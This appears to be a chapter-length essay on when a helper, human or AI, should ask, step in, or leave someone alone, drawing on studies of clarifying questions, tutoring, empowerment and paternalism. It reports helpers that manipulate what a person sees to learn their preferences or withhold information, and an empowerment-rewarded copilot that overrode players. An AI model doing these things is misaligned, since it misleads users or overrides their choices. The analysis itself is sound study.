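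A helper may have reason to hide information when it knows something it cannot tell the person. Suppose she is looking at a list of software versions, and only the helper knows which of them will work on her system. If it has no way to tell her, the best it can do is hide the ones that won't work. If she knows the helper does this, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. If the helper can send her a message, it doesn't need to hide anything.

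Another reason to interfere with what a person sees is to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors, so she picks the brand she slightly prefers. Later, the helper will have to choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors for her, and that choice matters to her much more. If the helper makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine now, her choice will reveal which kind she prefers. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the helper's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. But someone who takes the display at face value will choose between the computers believing that one is a graphics machine when neither is.

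Messages from the helper to the person do not remove this second incentive, because the missing information is her preferences, and she needs a way to state them. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send messages freely, they always have a best pair of strategies in which the helper hides nothing and the person can believe what she sees. The proof assumes that messages take no effort and that both players understand them. A helper with many decisions to make might have to ask so often that some of the incentive would return.

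The third reason is that people make mistakes, and more communication doesn't remove this reason. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the right setting and its value, while a summary gives only the right setting, so its reader expects it to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more errors when less is at stake, using the same kind of formula as in inverse planning. With the formula's reliability parameter β set to 1, people average 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because readers who learn that the setting is worth only 1 choose carelessly. The helper does slightly better by withholding the manual, but only if people make mistakes as the formula predicts.

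## When to ask before helping

A helper who doesn't know what someone wants can often just ask. The friend can ask the woman what her goal is, or offer to help and see whether she accepts. In the earlier shelf calculations, asking was best over a middle range of probabilities, but the value of asking was a guess. He can instead work out that value from what he would do after each answer.

### What an answer is worth

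The value of information is how much better, on average, the helper's next choice would be with the answer than without it. Decision theorists have used the idea since the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI assistants that must either question a user or get on with the task. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the best action given what the helper believes now, and its expected value.
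2. For each possible answer, revise the beliefs and find the best action and its expected value again.
3. Average the values from step 2, weighting each by the probability of that answer.
4. Subtract the value from step 1.

The assistant then subtracts the user's time and effort from each question's value. It asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts without asking if no question's value is above zero.

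Suppose the friend is 90% sure which shelf the panel is for, but only 50% sure that the woman would welcome help. The values are again invented:

- Help that she wants is worth 1 if he has the right shelf in mind, and 0.8 if he has to redo it.
- Help that she does not want is worth 0.
- Leaving her alone is worth 0.3 if she wants help and 0.9 if she doesn't.

Stepping in is worth 0.49 and leaving her alone is worth 0.6, so he stays where he is. If he asks which shelf it is, the answer removes all his doubt about her goal, but stepping in is then worth only 0.5. He would still stay on the sofa, so the information is worth zero. If he offers to help, he helps after a yes, which is worth 0.98, and leaves her alone after a no, which is worth 0.9. The average is 0.94, so offering is worth 0.34 more than leaving her alone, before he subtracts anything for interrupting her.

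If she had called him over, the offer would be pointless and the clarifying question would be worth 0.02. In practice, he could also learn something about whether he is welcome from a curt "middle". She may also say "no, I'm fine" to avoid bothering him. If she did that half the time when she wanted help, the value of the offer would fall from 0.34 to 0.17.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a proof that information has no value if the helper will do the same thing whatever the answer. Some answers make that action look better and others worse, but its value averaged over the possible answers is unchanged. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give an example about blending sweets. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so a planner who never asked would lose nothing. Learning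 the true price of maltose, however, changes the best recipe.

Asking may still be courteous when the answer won't change what the helper does. If the frame starts to tip, the friend will grab it whatever she says, but he can still say "Shall I get that?" as he reaches. If she likes to be consulted, that is a benefit of asking separate from anything he learns. The question is no longer courteous if she says no and he carries on anyway, so he should ask out of courtesy only when he expects a yes or could respect a no.

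### Two panels and the cost of a mistake

Suppose the woman asks him to pass her the next panel, and two panels seem equally likely. Giving her the right one is worth 1. Asking which one she means reduces that value by 0.1. If he guesses wrong, she hands the panel back and he fetches the other, which reduces it by 0.2.

Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the two choices tie. A change in the cost of a mistake breaks the tie:

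| If he guesses wrong | Value of asking | Value of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting it costs 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Correcting it costs 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He has glued it in place, and the result is worth 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In general, he should ask if:

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Even with glue, he should help without asking once he is more than 90% sure, because the expected loss from a mistake is then below 0.1. He would need to be surer if a mistake also ruined the rest of the shelf.

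Many AI assistants use a simpler rule and ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed level, regardless of what is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information method on tasks that included guessing an animal, where a correct guess was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. An assistant that always stops at 90% confidence would accept the same chance of error in both. The value-of-information method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost.

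### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR, a program that makes this comparison in ordinary language. One of their test questions was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user could mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. REVOIR handles such a request in five steps:

1. A language model lists five things the user could mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to sum to one, serve as probabilities.
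2. The program drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve each of those intentions. The weighted average is the value of acting now. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the program also simulates the corrections and adds the expected value of a second attempt.
3. It drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply that a user with each intention would give, revises the probabilities and estimates how good its answer would then be.
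4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer. After a reply or a correction, it goes through the steps again.

Sometimes a helper can avoid the choice by covering several possible intentions at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, listing the actor from each version of the film. At every reasoning setting except the lowest, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. But the scoring did not penalise length, and a user who wanted one name had to read four or five. This approach also doesn't work for the shelf, because the friend cannot fit one panel in two places.

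The team also tried REVOIR on household tasks from a benchmark that Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ADAPT*. An assistant in a simulated kitchen has to prepare food such as an omelette without being told the user's preferences, which might include non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Patel and colleagues had trained a language model to imitate another model that had been given the preferences, and to ask a question when the answer would help it imitate that model. The table shows the share of preferences each method satisfied. Familiar users are those whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

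| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Patel and colleagues' trained model | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, without examples of other users | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

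With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The test barely penalized questions, but REVOIR stopped after two because it estimated almost no benefit from a third. Careful reasoning about questions was only part of the reason for the improvement. The versions in the table keep a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead considered complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as a language model with simple instructions. A helper can calculate the value of an answer correctly and still choose badly if it considers a poor set of possibilities.

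The setting with corrections matches the two-panel example. Using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. A variant that tried to reduce its uncertainty even when this didn't improve the answer asked 9.1 questions when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections.

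Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off. As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, it asked fewer questions, and very few above the low setting. Its answers did not steadily improve. The team suggests that the models used the extra computation to try to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the request.

Some newer models ask readily but often about the wrong things. Tang, Fan and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. In one task, two minibuses have new return times that sound equally important, but only one changes the best route. Three of the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matching facts that didn't. The fourth hardly asked anything. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions on average but learned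 only 37% of the facts that mattered.

### Simulated users and real ones

REVOIR's users are language models that always begin with a request, so the program never has to determine whether they want its help. It can ask a clarifying question or act, but it cannot hold back. The results are good evidence about clarifying questions after a request, but they do not test unrequested help.

The simulated users also differ from people in how they correct mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had volunteers read some of the conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it had rejected. People may therefore accept more mistakes than simulated users do, at least when they are only reading the conversations.

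When people do object, they often don't say what is wrong. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the AI proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact the AI needed to fix it, compared with 7% of the replies from a standard simulated operator. With two panels, a plain "no" is enough, because it identifies the other panel. With four equally likely panels, guessing is worth 0.85 if the woman names the right one after a first mistake. If she only says no each time, the friend makes 1.5 wrong guesses on average and guessing is worth 0.7. Asking at the start is worth 0.9 in both cases.

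Some evidence from real use favours acting first and accepting corrections. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving actions in advance. However, mistakes in code are often easy to reverse, and these users had given the agent a task.

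### Offers to people who have not asked

Offers of help can annoy people, even though offering seems the natural first step when nobody has made a request. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a program of the same name for smart glasses and phones. Twenty people recorded 92 hours of their daily lives, then rated the help that ProAgent and three other programs generated from the recordings. Three quarters said that ProAgent was not intrusive, and the rest were neutral.

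The other programs often asked whether the user needed help, which participants often saw as an unnecessary interruption. They preferred concrete information, such as when the next train would arrive or whether a product was cheaper online. Yang and colleagues do not report how many participants complained about the generic questions. The other programs also stepped in more often and at less relevant moments, so the wording may not have been the only problem. Participants were also rating recorded situations, so they were not interrupted themselves.

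The preference makes sense for help like an arrival time, which takes a glance to read and is easy to ignore. Suppose seeing the time has a value of 1 for a user who wants it and -0.02 for one who doesn't, and answering a question has a value of -0.1 for either. Showing the time is then always better than asking first, though the program should do neither if the chance that the user wants it is below about 2%. The same reasoning would not justify taking a panel out of someone's hands, which is much harder to ignore. Even for information, people disagreed about what was worth showing. Some welcomed price comparisons for expensive goods but not for everyday ones, and others found them promotional.

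People also differ in how readily they offer help. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yu Niiya and Syamil Yakin describe a survey of 598 Americans and 1,590 Japanese. Respondents said how likely they were to give up a train seat to a woman who appeared pregnant, or to speak to someone squatting by the road who appeared sick. Those who cared more about supporting others were more willing to do so, even when there was only a 10% chance that the person needed help. Those who wanted to appear kind were generally no more willing than others.

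If there is a 10% chance that someone needs help, offering it is worthwhile only if missing a real need is more than nine times as bad as making an unwanted offer. Caring people may believe that it is, since Niiya and Yakin found that they expected offers to do more good, both for the other person and for themselves. The survey asked people what they would do, not what they had done, and did not ask how it felt to receive such an offer. Niiya and Yakin advise hesitant helpers to say "so what?" to their worries about how they will look. This is reasonable if the only worry is the helper's own embarrassment. But the woman on the train may be embarrassed too, particularly if she isn't pregnant, and an offer can be as threatening as help already given.

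*Will This Help Be Helpful?* (Niiya, Handron and Markus, 2022) reports that Japanese respondents were less willing than Americans to help when the need was uncertain, but about equally willing when it was clear. In a separate study, the researchers asked people to imagine walking past a stranger who had tripped, and to explain why they hadn't stopped. Among Japanese respondents, 36.5% gave as their first reason that the stranger might not need or want help, compared with 18.6% of Americans. One answer was that helping "could have been an unwelcome favor". The researchers note that people in Japan worry more about repaying favours, so an offer may be a greater burden there. People can therefore hold back out of concern for the stranger as much as out of indifference.

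### When a question only moves the burden

Asking is better when the person's answer could change what the helper does, and when a wrong guess is likely or serious enough to justify the interruption. The person must also be able to answer. The woman may have spent a minute turning the panel over because she doesn't know which way the holes face. If so, asking her won't tell her friend, and he would do better to look at the picture on the box.

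Questions also give the person unnecessary work when the helper could find the answer just as easily. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it asks more when it has more reason to be unsure. In 12% of the cases where it stopped, it requested passwords or other access, which perhaps only the user could provide. In another 21%, it stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results. Some of these requests may have been unavoidable, but if the agent could have run the tests itself, it gave the user unnecessary work. In another 35%, it offered a choice between approaches, which is useful if the user has a preference. If either approach would do, the user has to study both to make a decision that hardly matters. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary.

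The wording of an offer also affects the burden. If the friend asks, "Do you need any help?", the woman has to work out what has gone wrong and what her friend could do about it, while she is still holding the panel. She can answer "Shall I hold that while you put the screws in?" with just a yes or a no.

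## When to leave a struggling person alone

If the friend asks a good question, he may learn which shelf the woman is building and what has gone wrong with the panel. Even if he then knows exactly how to help, he might have a reason not to. She may learn something by working it out, she may want to have built the shelf herself, or she may have decided to do it her own way. Any of these could be a reason never to step in, whereas a need for more evidence is only a reason to wait until he has it.

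### The assistance dilemma

A tutor who explains a step gets the student past it, but the student may be no better at doing it alone. If the tutor says nothing, the student may get useful practice or waste an hour. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of balancing giving help against withholding it so that students learn the most. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, which cites their work, describes this as a central dispute between people who favour direct instruction and people who favour discovery, and says neither side is likely to be proved right. The best level of help depends on what the student already knows and is supposed to learn, so researchers have to measure it.

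The dilemma arises because help can save time on this task but lose time on later ones. Suppose the shelf has six panels with the same row of holes, and the woman is stuck on the first. She will spend four more minutes on it if her friend leaves her alone than if he turns it round for her. But if she works out the rule about the holes, she will save two minutes on each of the other five panels, or ten in all. Assuming she would learn nothing from watching him, leaving her alone saves time overall if the chance that she works it out is above 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. He could also tell her the rule. If that would save her five of the ten minutes on average, he should keep quiet only if the chance is above (4 + 5) ÷ 10, or 0.9. The case for letting her struggle is much weaker when a short explanation would teach her nearly as much.

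Doing the whole task for a learner seems to teach very little. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learning to assemble a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to continue. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and then asked the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

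Taking over may also make a child try less hard next time. In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Julia Leonard and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on a new challenge after an adult had taken over a difficult task. Because this was an experiment, the result can't be explained by adults stepping in more often for children who already give up easily. But children who persist longer don't necessarily learn more, and giving up early is sensible if a task is hopeless.

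There is also evidence against holding back. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, cite a review which concluded that students often fail to seek help when they need it. Some students who do ask avoid thinking, for example by requesting hints until the answer appears. Kotalwar and colleagues also cite research in which learning was concentrated at the moments when a student got stuck, made an error or was unsure. Good human tutors use these moments by letting students do as much of the work as possible. But they step in on errors soon enough to prevent floundering, since a student who repeats a wrong move for ten minutes is mostly practising it.

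### A mathematics tutor that usually waits

In October 2026, Kotalwar and colleagues published a trial of an AI tutor designed to wait unless it had good evidence of a problem. They recruited 117 adults in the United States who had studied calculus, many of them years earlier. Each person worked on paper for 35 minutes under a phone camera, with one of three randomly assigned tutors. The first tutor saw only typed messages. The second also saw the page whenever the learner sent a message. The third watched the page throughout and could speak up without being asked.

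Each time this tutor checked the page, it could point out a clear and important error, help with a step that had stalled over several checks, or wait. Waiting was the default, and a pause alone did not count as being stuck. When the tutor pointed out an error, it explained what was wrong and gave a hint, but left the learner to correct it. It made 5,047 checks and waited after 96% of them. It sent 167 unrequested messages, 157 about errors and ten about stalled steps. Eight of its 40 learners received none.

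Everyone took a nine-question test without AI before and after the session. The last column adjusts for differences in the first score.

| Tutor | Score before | Score after | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only messages | 2.98 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| Also sees the page when the learner writes | 3.70 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Watches the page and can speak up | 3.38 | 4.90 | 4.88 |

All three groups improved, and their adjusted scores did not differ detectably. The trial could not detect differences smaller than about 0.9 points, so unrequested help may have modestly raised or lowered scores. People with low starting scores may have gained more from the watching tutor, but Kotalwar and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis for a larger study. The trial also had no group without a tutor, and even the watching tutor sent about 80% of its messages in reply to learners, so the comparison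 provides little evidence about how much people would have learned by struggling alone.

Most of those who received unrequested messages did not find them disruptive. On average, they rated the statement that the messages had interrupted their work 2.45 out of 7. Twenty of the 117 participants wanted the tutor to step in more without being asked, while 16 wanted to keep doing the steps themselves. One participant wanted it to point out mistakes unprompted, but not the next step. That is a sensible rule for a learner, because someone who hasn't noticed a mistake isn't struggling with it yet. If the tutor stays silent, they have nothing to work out until something goes wrong.

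### When doing it yourself is the goal

The woman bought the kit to find out whether she could build the shelf alone. That is a reason to hold back even if she never plans to build another shelf and so has no use for what she would learn. Suppose she has a 40% chance of finishing today by herself and is certain to finish with help. The invented values below show how good each outcome would be for her under two goals.

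| | She mainly wants a shelf | She wants to build it herself |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes alone | 10 | 10 |
| She finishes with his help | 9 | 3 |
| She does not finish today | 2 | 5 |

If she mainly wants a shelf, leaving her alone is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and helping is worth 9. If she wants to build it herself, leaving her alone is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and helping is worth 3. A friend who judged his help by whether the shelf got finished would help in both cases, because helping raises the chance of a finished shelf from 40% to 100%. His measure fails in the second case, where helping would leave her much worse off, because it ignores who built the shelf.

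If a woman is struggling to build a shelf, a friend who tells her which way the holes face takes away her chance to build it alone, because she can't forget what he said. If he stays quiet, she can still succeed without him, and he can still help later.

People who want to do something themselves may still welcome some help. The woman is using a kit and printed instructions, and she may be happy for someone to hold the frame. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects so the person can walk through, or it could carry the person to the end. Du and colleagues note that either could be appropriate, depending on the context. Someone who is exhausted may prefer to be carried.

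The friend should also be careful about assuming that she wants to do it alone, because he would like to finish his chapter and that belief gives him a reason not to help. He needs some evidence from her, such as telling him so, turning down an earlier offer, or ignoring an easier route, like the crossword solver who never looks at the answers.

### Whose decision it is

A woman building a shelf can be entitled to refuse help even if she has nothing to learn from the task and no particular wish to do it alone. Suppose she wants the holes in a panel to face outwards so that she can hang hooks from them, and her friend thinks this will look terrible. He might be right, but he shouldn't turn the panel round while she is out of the room, because it is her shelf and the choice is hers.

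This would be paternalistic help, because he would be putting his view of her good above her own choice. Three-year-olds already give a mild form of it, as Alia Martin and Kristina Olson found in *When kids know better* (2013). In their first experiment, an adult asked 19 children for one of two objects within the child's reach, such as an intact cup or one with a hole in the bottom, to pour water into. According to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the children handed over the requested object in 97.4% of trials when it worked, but in only 31.6% when it didn't. In most of the other trials, they gave the adult the working one, and they often explained why.

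The children were paying attention to what the adult wanted the objects for, rather than simply preferring intact ones. When she wanted to throw the objects away, they usually gave her whatever she asked for. They also handed over the cup with a hole when she wanted it to cut circles in play dough, since the hole made no difference.

Two-year-olds can do something similar. In *What you really want* (Anderson and Martin, 2023), an adult who wanted to play music by putting a block in a tube asked for one that she could see. When every block worked, 19 of 20 children gave her a visible one. When only the blocks hidden in another container worked, 15 of 20 fetched one of those instead. In a further test, the adult wanted to build a tower, for which any block would do, and children chose about equally between the two kinds.

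The adults in these experiments seemed not to know that what they had asked for was useless. Anderson and Martin point out that overriding a request is easier to justify when the person lacks information than when they know the consequences and want the thing anyway. Only the second case really tests whether children will overrule someone's wishes. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, a study of 100 five-year-olds, someone asked for chocolate that would make them sick. Children gave fruit snacks instead, but they did not override the request when the only alternative was carrots. They seem to have cared about what the person would enjoy as well as what was good for them.

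### Ignorance, danger and incapacity

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill writes, an onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, the onlooker should warn the man and let him decide. Mill makes an exception for children and for anyone who is delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. His example contains three possible justifications for paternalistic help, and each needs a different argument.

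The argument from ignorance goes:

1. The man wants to reach the other side without falling in.
2. He doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe, and would turn back if he did.
3. Nobody can tell him in time.
4. Stopping him therefore does what he would want, so an onlooker may stop him.

The second premise is open to doubt, because the onlooker is guessing what the man knows and what he would choose if he knew more. He might know that the bridge is rotten and be crossing it to reach a drowning child. The best reply is that holding him for a moment, until he can explain, does much less harm than letting an ignorant man fall. But once he has heard the warning and still wants to go on, his ignorance no longer justifies holding him. The woman's friend has plenty of time to mention the holes, so the woman's ignorance could justify a remark but not taking the panel. The children in Martin and Olson's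 study could likewise have handed over the cup with the hole and told the adult about the hole.

Some people think that serious danger can justify overriding even an informed choice:

1. Without help, the person will probably suffer severe and lasting harm.
2. The helper can prevent it by interfering in a much smaller way.
3. A large enough benefit to the person outweighs the wrong of overriding their choice.
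4. The helper may therefore step in, even if the person understands the danger.

Mill would reject the third premise. He holds that when harm is a risk rather than a certainty, only the person taking the risk can judge whether their reason for taking it is good enough. Mountaineers and people who choose dangerous surgery may value things that an onlooker gives little weight. A defender of the premise can answer that death also ends a person's ability to choose, and that Mill denies that freedom includes the right to sell oneself into slavery. This answer is partly convincing, but it applies only to extreme harms, and even then many countries let competent adults refuse life-saving treatment. Danger gives a helper a strong reason to find out quickly whether the person knows the risk, but it is much less clear that it entitles the helper to overrule someone who does.

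Incapacity supplies a different kind of reason, because it calls into question whether the person has made a real choice:

1. A choice binds other people only if the person can understand what is at stake and weigh it up.
2. The person cannot do this now, for this decision.
3. Waiting until they can would lead to serious harm.
4. A helper may therefore decide for them in the meantime, following their known wishes as far as possible.

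This argument is easy to abuse. If a helper treats a refusal as proof that someone isn't thinking clearly, nobody can ever refuse competently. People with disabilities have particular reason to worry, since strangers may mistake difficulty moving or speaking for difficulty deciding. The helper therefore has to judge how the person reasons about the decision at hand, not whether the decision seems wise. A toddler can't decide whether a bridge is safe but can decide whether to accept a hug. Mill's exception for absorption also needs care. A woman too absorbed to notice a glass panel tipping needs someone to catch it, but someone happily working on a puzzle can look just as absorbed and need no help.

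### Widening what a person can do

A helper might avoid some of these judgements by making it easier for the person to reach many different goals, without trying to work out which one they have. Du and colleagues give their robots this aim by rewarding them for increasing human empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. The formal definition is:

empowerment = the highest possible mutual information between a sequence of the person's actions and the state they end in

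Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different rooms, and D leads to the same room as C. Counting only the rooms, opening B and C gives the person two possible destinations, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening A and D as well adds no empowerment. The robot can work this out without knowing which room the person wants.

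Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person. A robot that could move the blocks tried 1,000 random sequences of moves, counted the different end states and took the logarithm of that count. They compared this robot with others that tried to infer the person's goal, in 100 trials with different goals.

| How the robot decides what to do | Person reaches the goal | Average steps, if successful |
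|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the true one. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence, so it never corrected the mistake. The empowerment robot avoided this problem, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

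Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a video game in which they landed a spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot estimated it by simulating ten random flights from each position and measuring how widely their end points varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time when this measure was added to the copilot's reward, compared with 17% without it. The copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

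Du and colleagues' method became unreliable in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, uses "effective empowerment", which depends on what the person actually tends to do. An option that the person never uses adds nothing. The program learns to predict later states in two ways, with and without knowing the person's current action, and rewards the helper according to the difference:

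reward = log (probability of a later state, given the person's action ÷ probability of that state without knowing the action)

Suppose a cook ends up at the stove 30% of the time overall, but 90% of the time after turning left. A left turn that leads to the stove then scores log₂(90/30), or about 1.6 bits. The helper learns to act in ways that raise this score on average over time. In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, teams scored 91 with this helper, 69 with one that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. However, the cooks were programs trained to imitate people, and Myers and colleagues did not test the helper with real people.

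Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, greater effective empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum reward, averaged over their possible goals. One assumption is that the goals are spread evenly over everything a person could want. The guarantee is weak for someone with one particular goal, especially if reaching it means giving up other options. They give the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. A helper that only tried to keep the family's options open would get in the way of having children. The same helper might hide the glue from the person building the shelf, because loose panels can still be made into a bench.

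Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a robot rewarded for assisting one user can leave a bystander with less control, so that the result is the same whatever the bystander does. For example, a robot clearing boxes from a corridor for one person might stack them against a neighbour's door.

Empowerment also does not depend on whether the person wants help. If someone is trying to solve a maze, a robot could remove the walls and greatly increase the number of places the person can reach. To leave the walls alone, the robot would need to know that the person wants to solve the maze, which is the kind of goal inference this approach was supposed to avoid.

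## Studies of robots and software that help unasked

Researchers can learn when people want help by having people try helpers that step in at different moments and asking which they liked. In one experiment, people liked a robot best when it helped constantly. In another, at least half the players of a game minimised or abandoned an AI adviser that commented on every move.

### Preparing trays with a robot

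Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people arrange objects on a food tray with a two-armed robot that sat across the table. Both could use the middle of the table, but only the robot could handle objects in the strip nearest to it, and only the person could handle those on the opposite side. Each participant did one task with four objects and one with six under each of three rules:

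- Requested help: the robot moved an object only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?"
- Need-triggered help: the robot followed the person's progress and acted when an expected step did not happen in time.
- Constant help: the robot acted whenever it could do something useful that didn't conflict with what the person was doing.

The robot always had the target layout of the tray and chose which object to move, so a person who asked for help controlled only the timing. At the end, participants ranked the three rules.

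| Rule | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant help | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Requested help | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Need-triggered help | 1 | 3 | 14 |

Speed does not explain this order. With requested help, both tasks took significantly longer than with constant help, and the six-object task also took longer than with need-triggered help. People spent more time idle when they had to ask, partly because a few of them had the robot do everything it could. Even so, most preferred asking to need-triggered help. Constant help was hardly faster than need-triggered help, even though the robot made about twice as many moves, because people handle objects much faster than the robot does.

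The rankings match the robot's share of the work more closely. The robot made about half the moves when it helped constantly, and people who could ask for help also gave it about half. When it helped only in response to need, it averaged just 1.17 moves in the four-object task and 1.56 in the six-object task. Participants called this version "lazy" and "hesitant", although they rated its ability to follow their actions no lower.

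The set-up probably made need-triggered help look worse than it would elsewhere. One object in each task started in the robot's strip, so nobody could finish without the robot. Someone who had placed everything else knew they needed help, but had to wait for the robot to detect a delay. The robot made an average of 1.17 moves, when the minimum was one, which suggests that it did little besides move that object. One participant said she had worked more slowly to give the robot time to help.

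The experiment also provides little evidence about unwanted help, because participants had come to prepare trays together with a robot and few people would want to finish such a tray alone. When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred to let the robot take the initiative and six preferred to control it. Baraglia and colleagues conclude that robots working alongside people should always take the initiative. They add that a mix of requests and initiative may work better when a robot knows only part of the task or cannot see reliably.

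### Opinions about a robot that nobody had used

The puzzle builders in San Martin and colleagues' study could get help only by asking a human assistant, who could not see them and first had to find out which piece was causing trouble. Ten of the 20 asked once, seven twice and one three times. Seventeen got stuck for around a minute at some point, nine of them for more than two minutes, and 14 showed clear signs of frustration. Two people never finished, and two others left out the hidden piece. Helping only on request is therefore not a safe default for people who are reluctant to ask.

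Eleven participants liked the idea of a robot that helped unasked, and eleven liked the idea of asking it for help. San Martin and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot that takes the initiative, but the counts support a narrower claim, that people would mind unsolicited help less from a robot than from a person.

Nine participants expected such a robot to reassure them, and eight thought they would perform better. But nine also worried that it would respond too quickly, and some thought that experts in particular would want it to wait longer. The people who had prepared trays with a robot complained instead that it was too slow to step in. The puzzle builders may have been right about their own task, which took more thought than moving objects to a tray, but they had never worked with such a robot.

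### Skill, usefulness and cost

People wanted a robot to wait longer before helping experts, which suggests that help is less welcome when the person is already good at the task. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati turn this idea into a rule for when a robot's offer is socially appropriate in *Should I Help?*. The paper presents a theoretical model with invented examples and no participants, so it does not test its predictions of how people might react.

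The robot should offer help if its usefulness to the person exceeds its cost to them. If both can work on the task at once, usefulness can be the time saved:

time saved = 1 ÷ person's skill − 1 ÷ (person's skill + robot's skill)

Skill here is the share of the task that someone completes in a minute. Suppose the robot would take ten minutes to prepare a tray alone. If the person is equally fast, they need ten minutes alone and five with the robot, so the robot saves five minutes. If the person is four times as fast, they need 2.5 minutes alone and two with the robot, so the robot saves half a minute. If the robot's involvement bothers the person as much as losing one minute, it should offer to help the slower person but not the faster one.

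Ramnauth and colleagues treat the downside of being helped as the same at every skill level. It includes looking incompetent to others, feeling less capable or independent, owing a favour and missing a chance to learn. They expect people to worry less about favours and other people's opinions when the helper is a robot. They also give extra value to help that lets someone meet a deadline they would otherwise miss, and no value to help that still leaves the person late.

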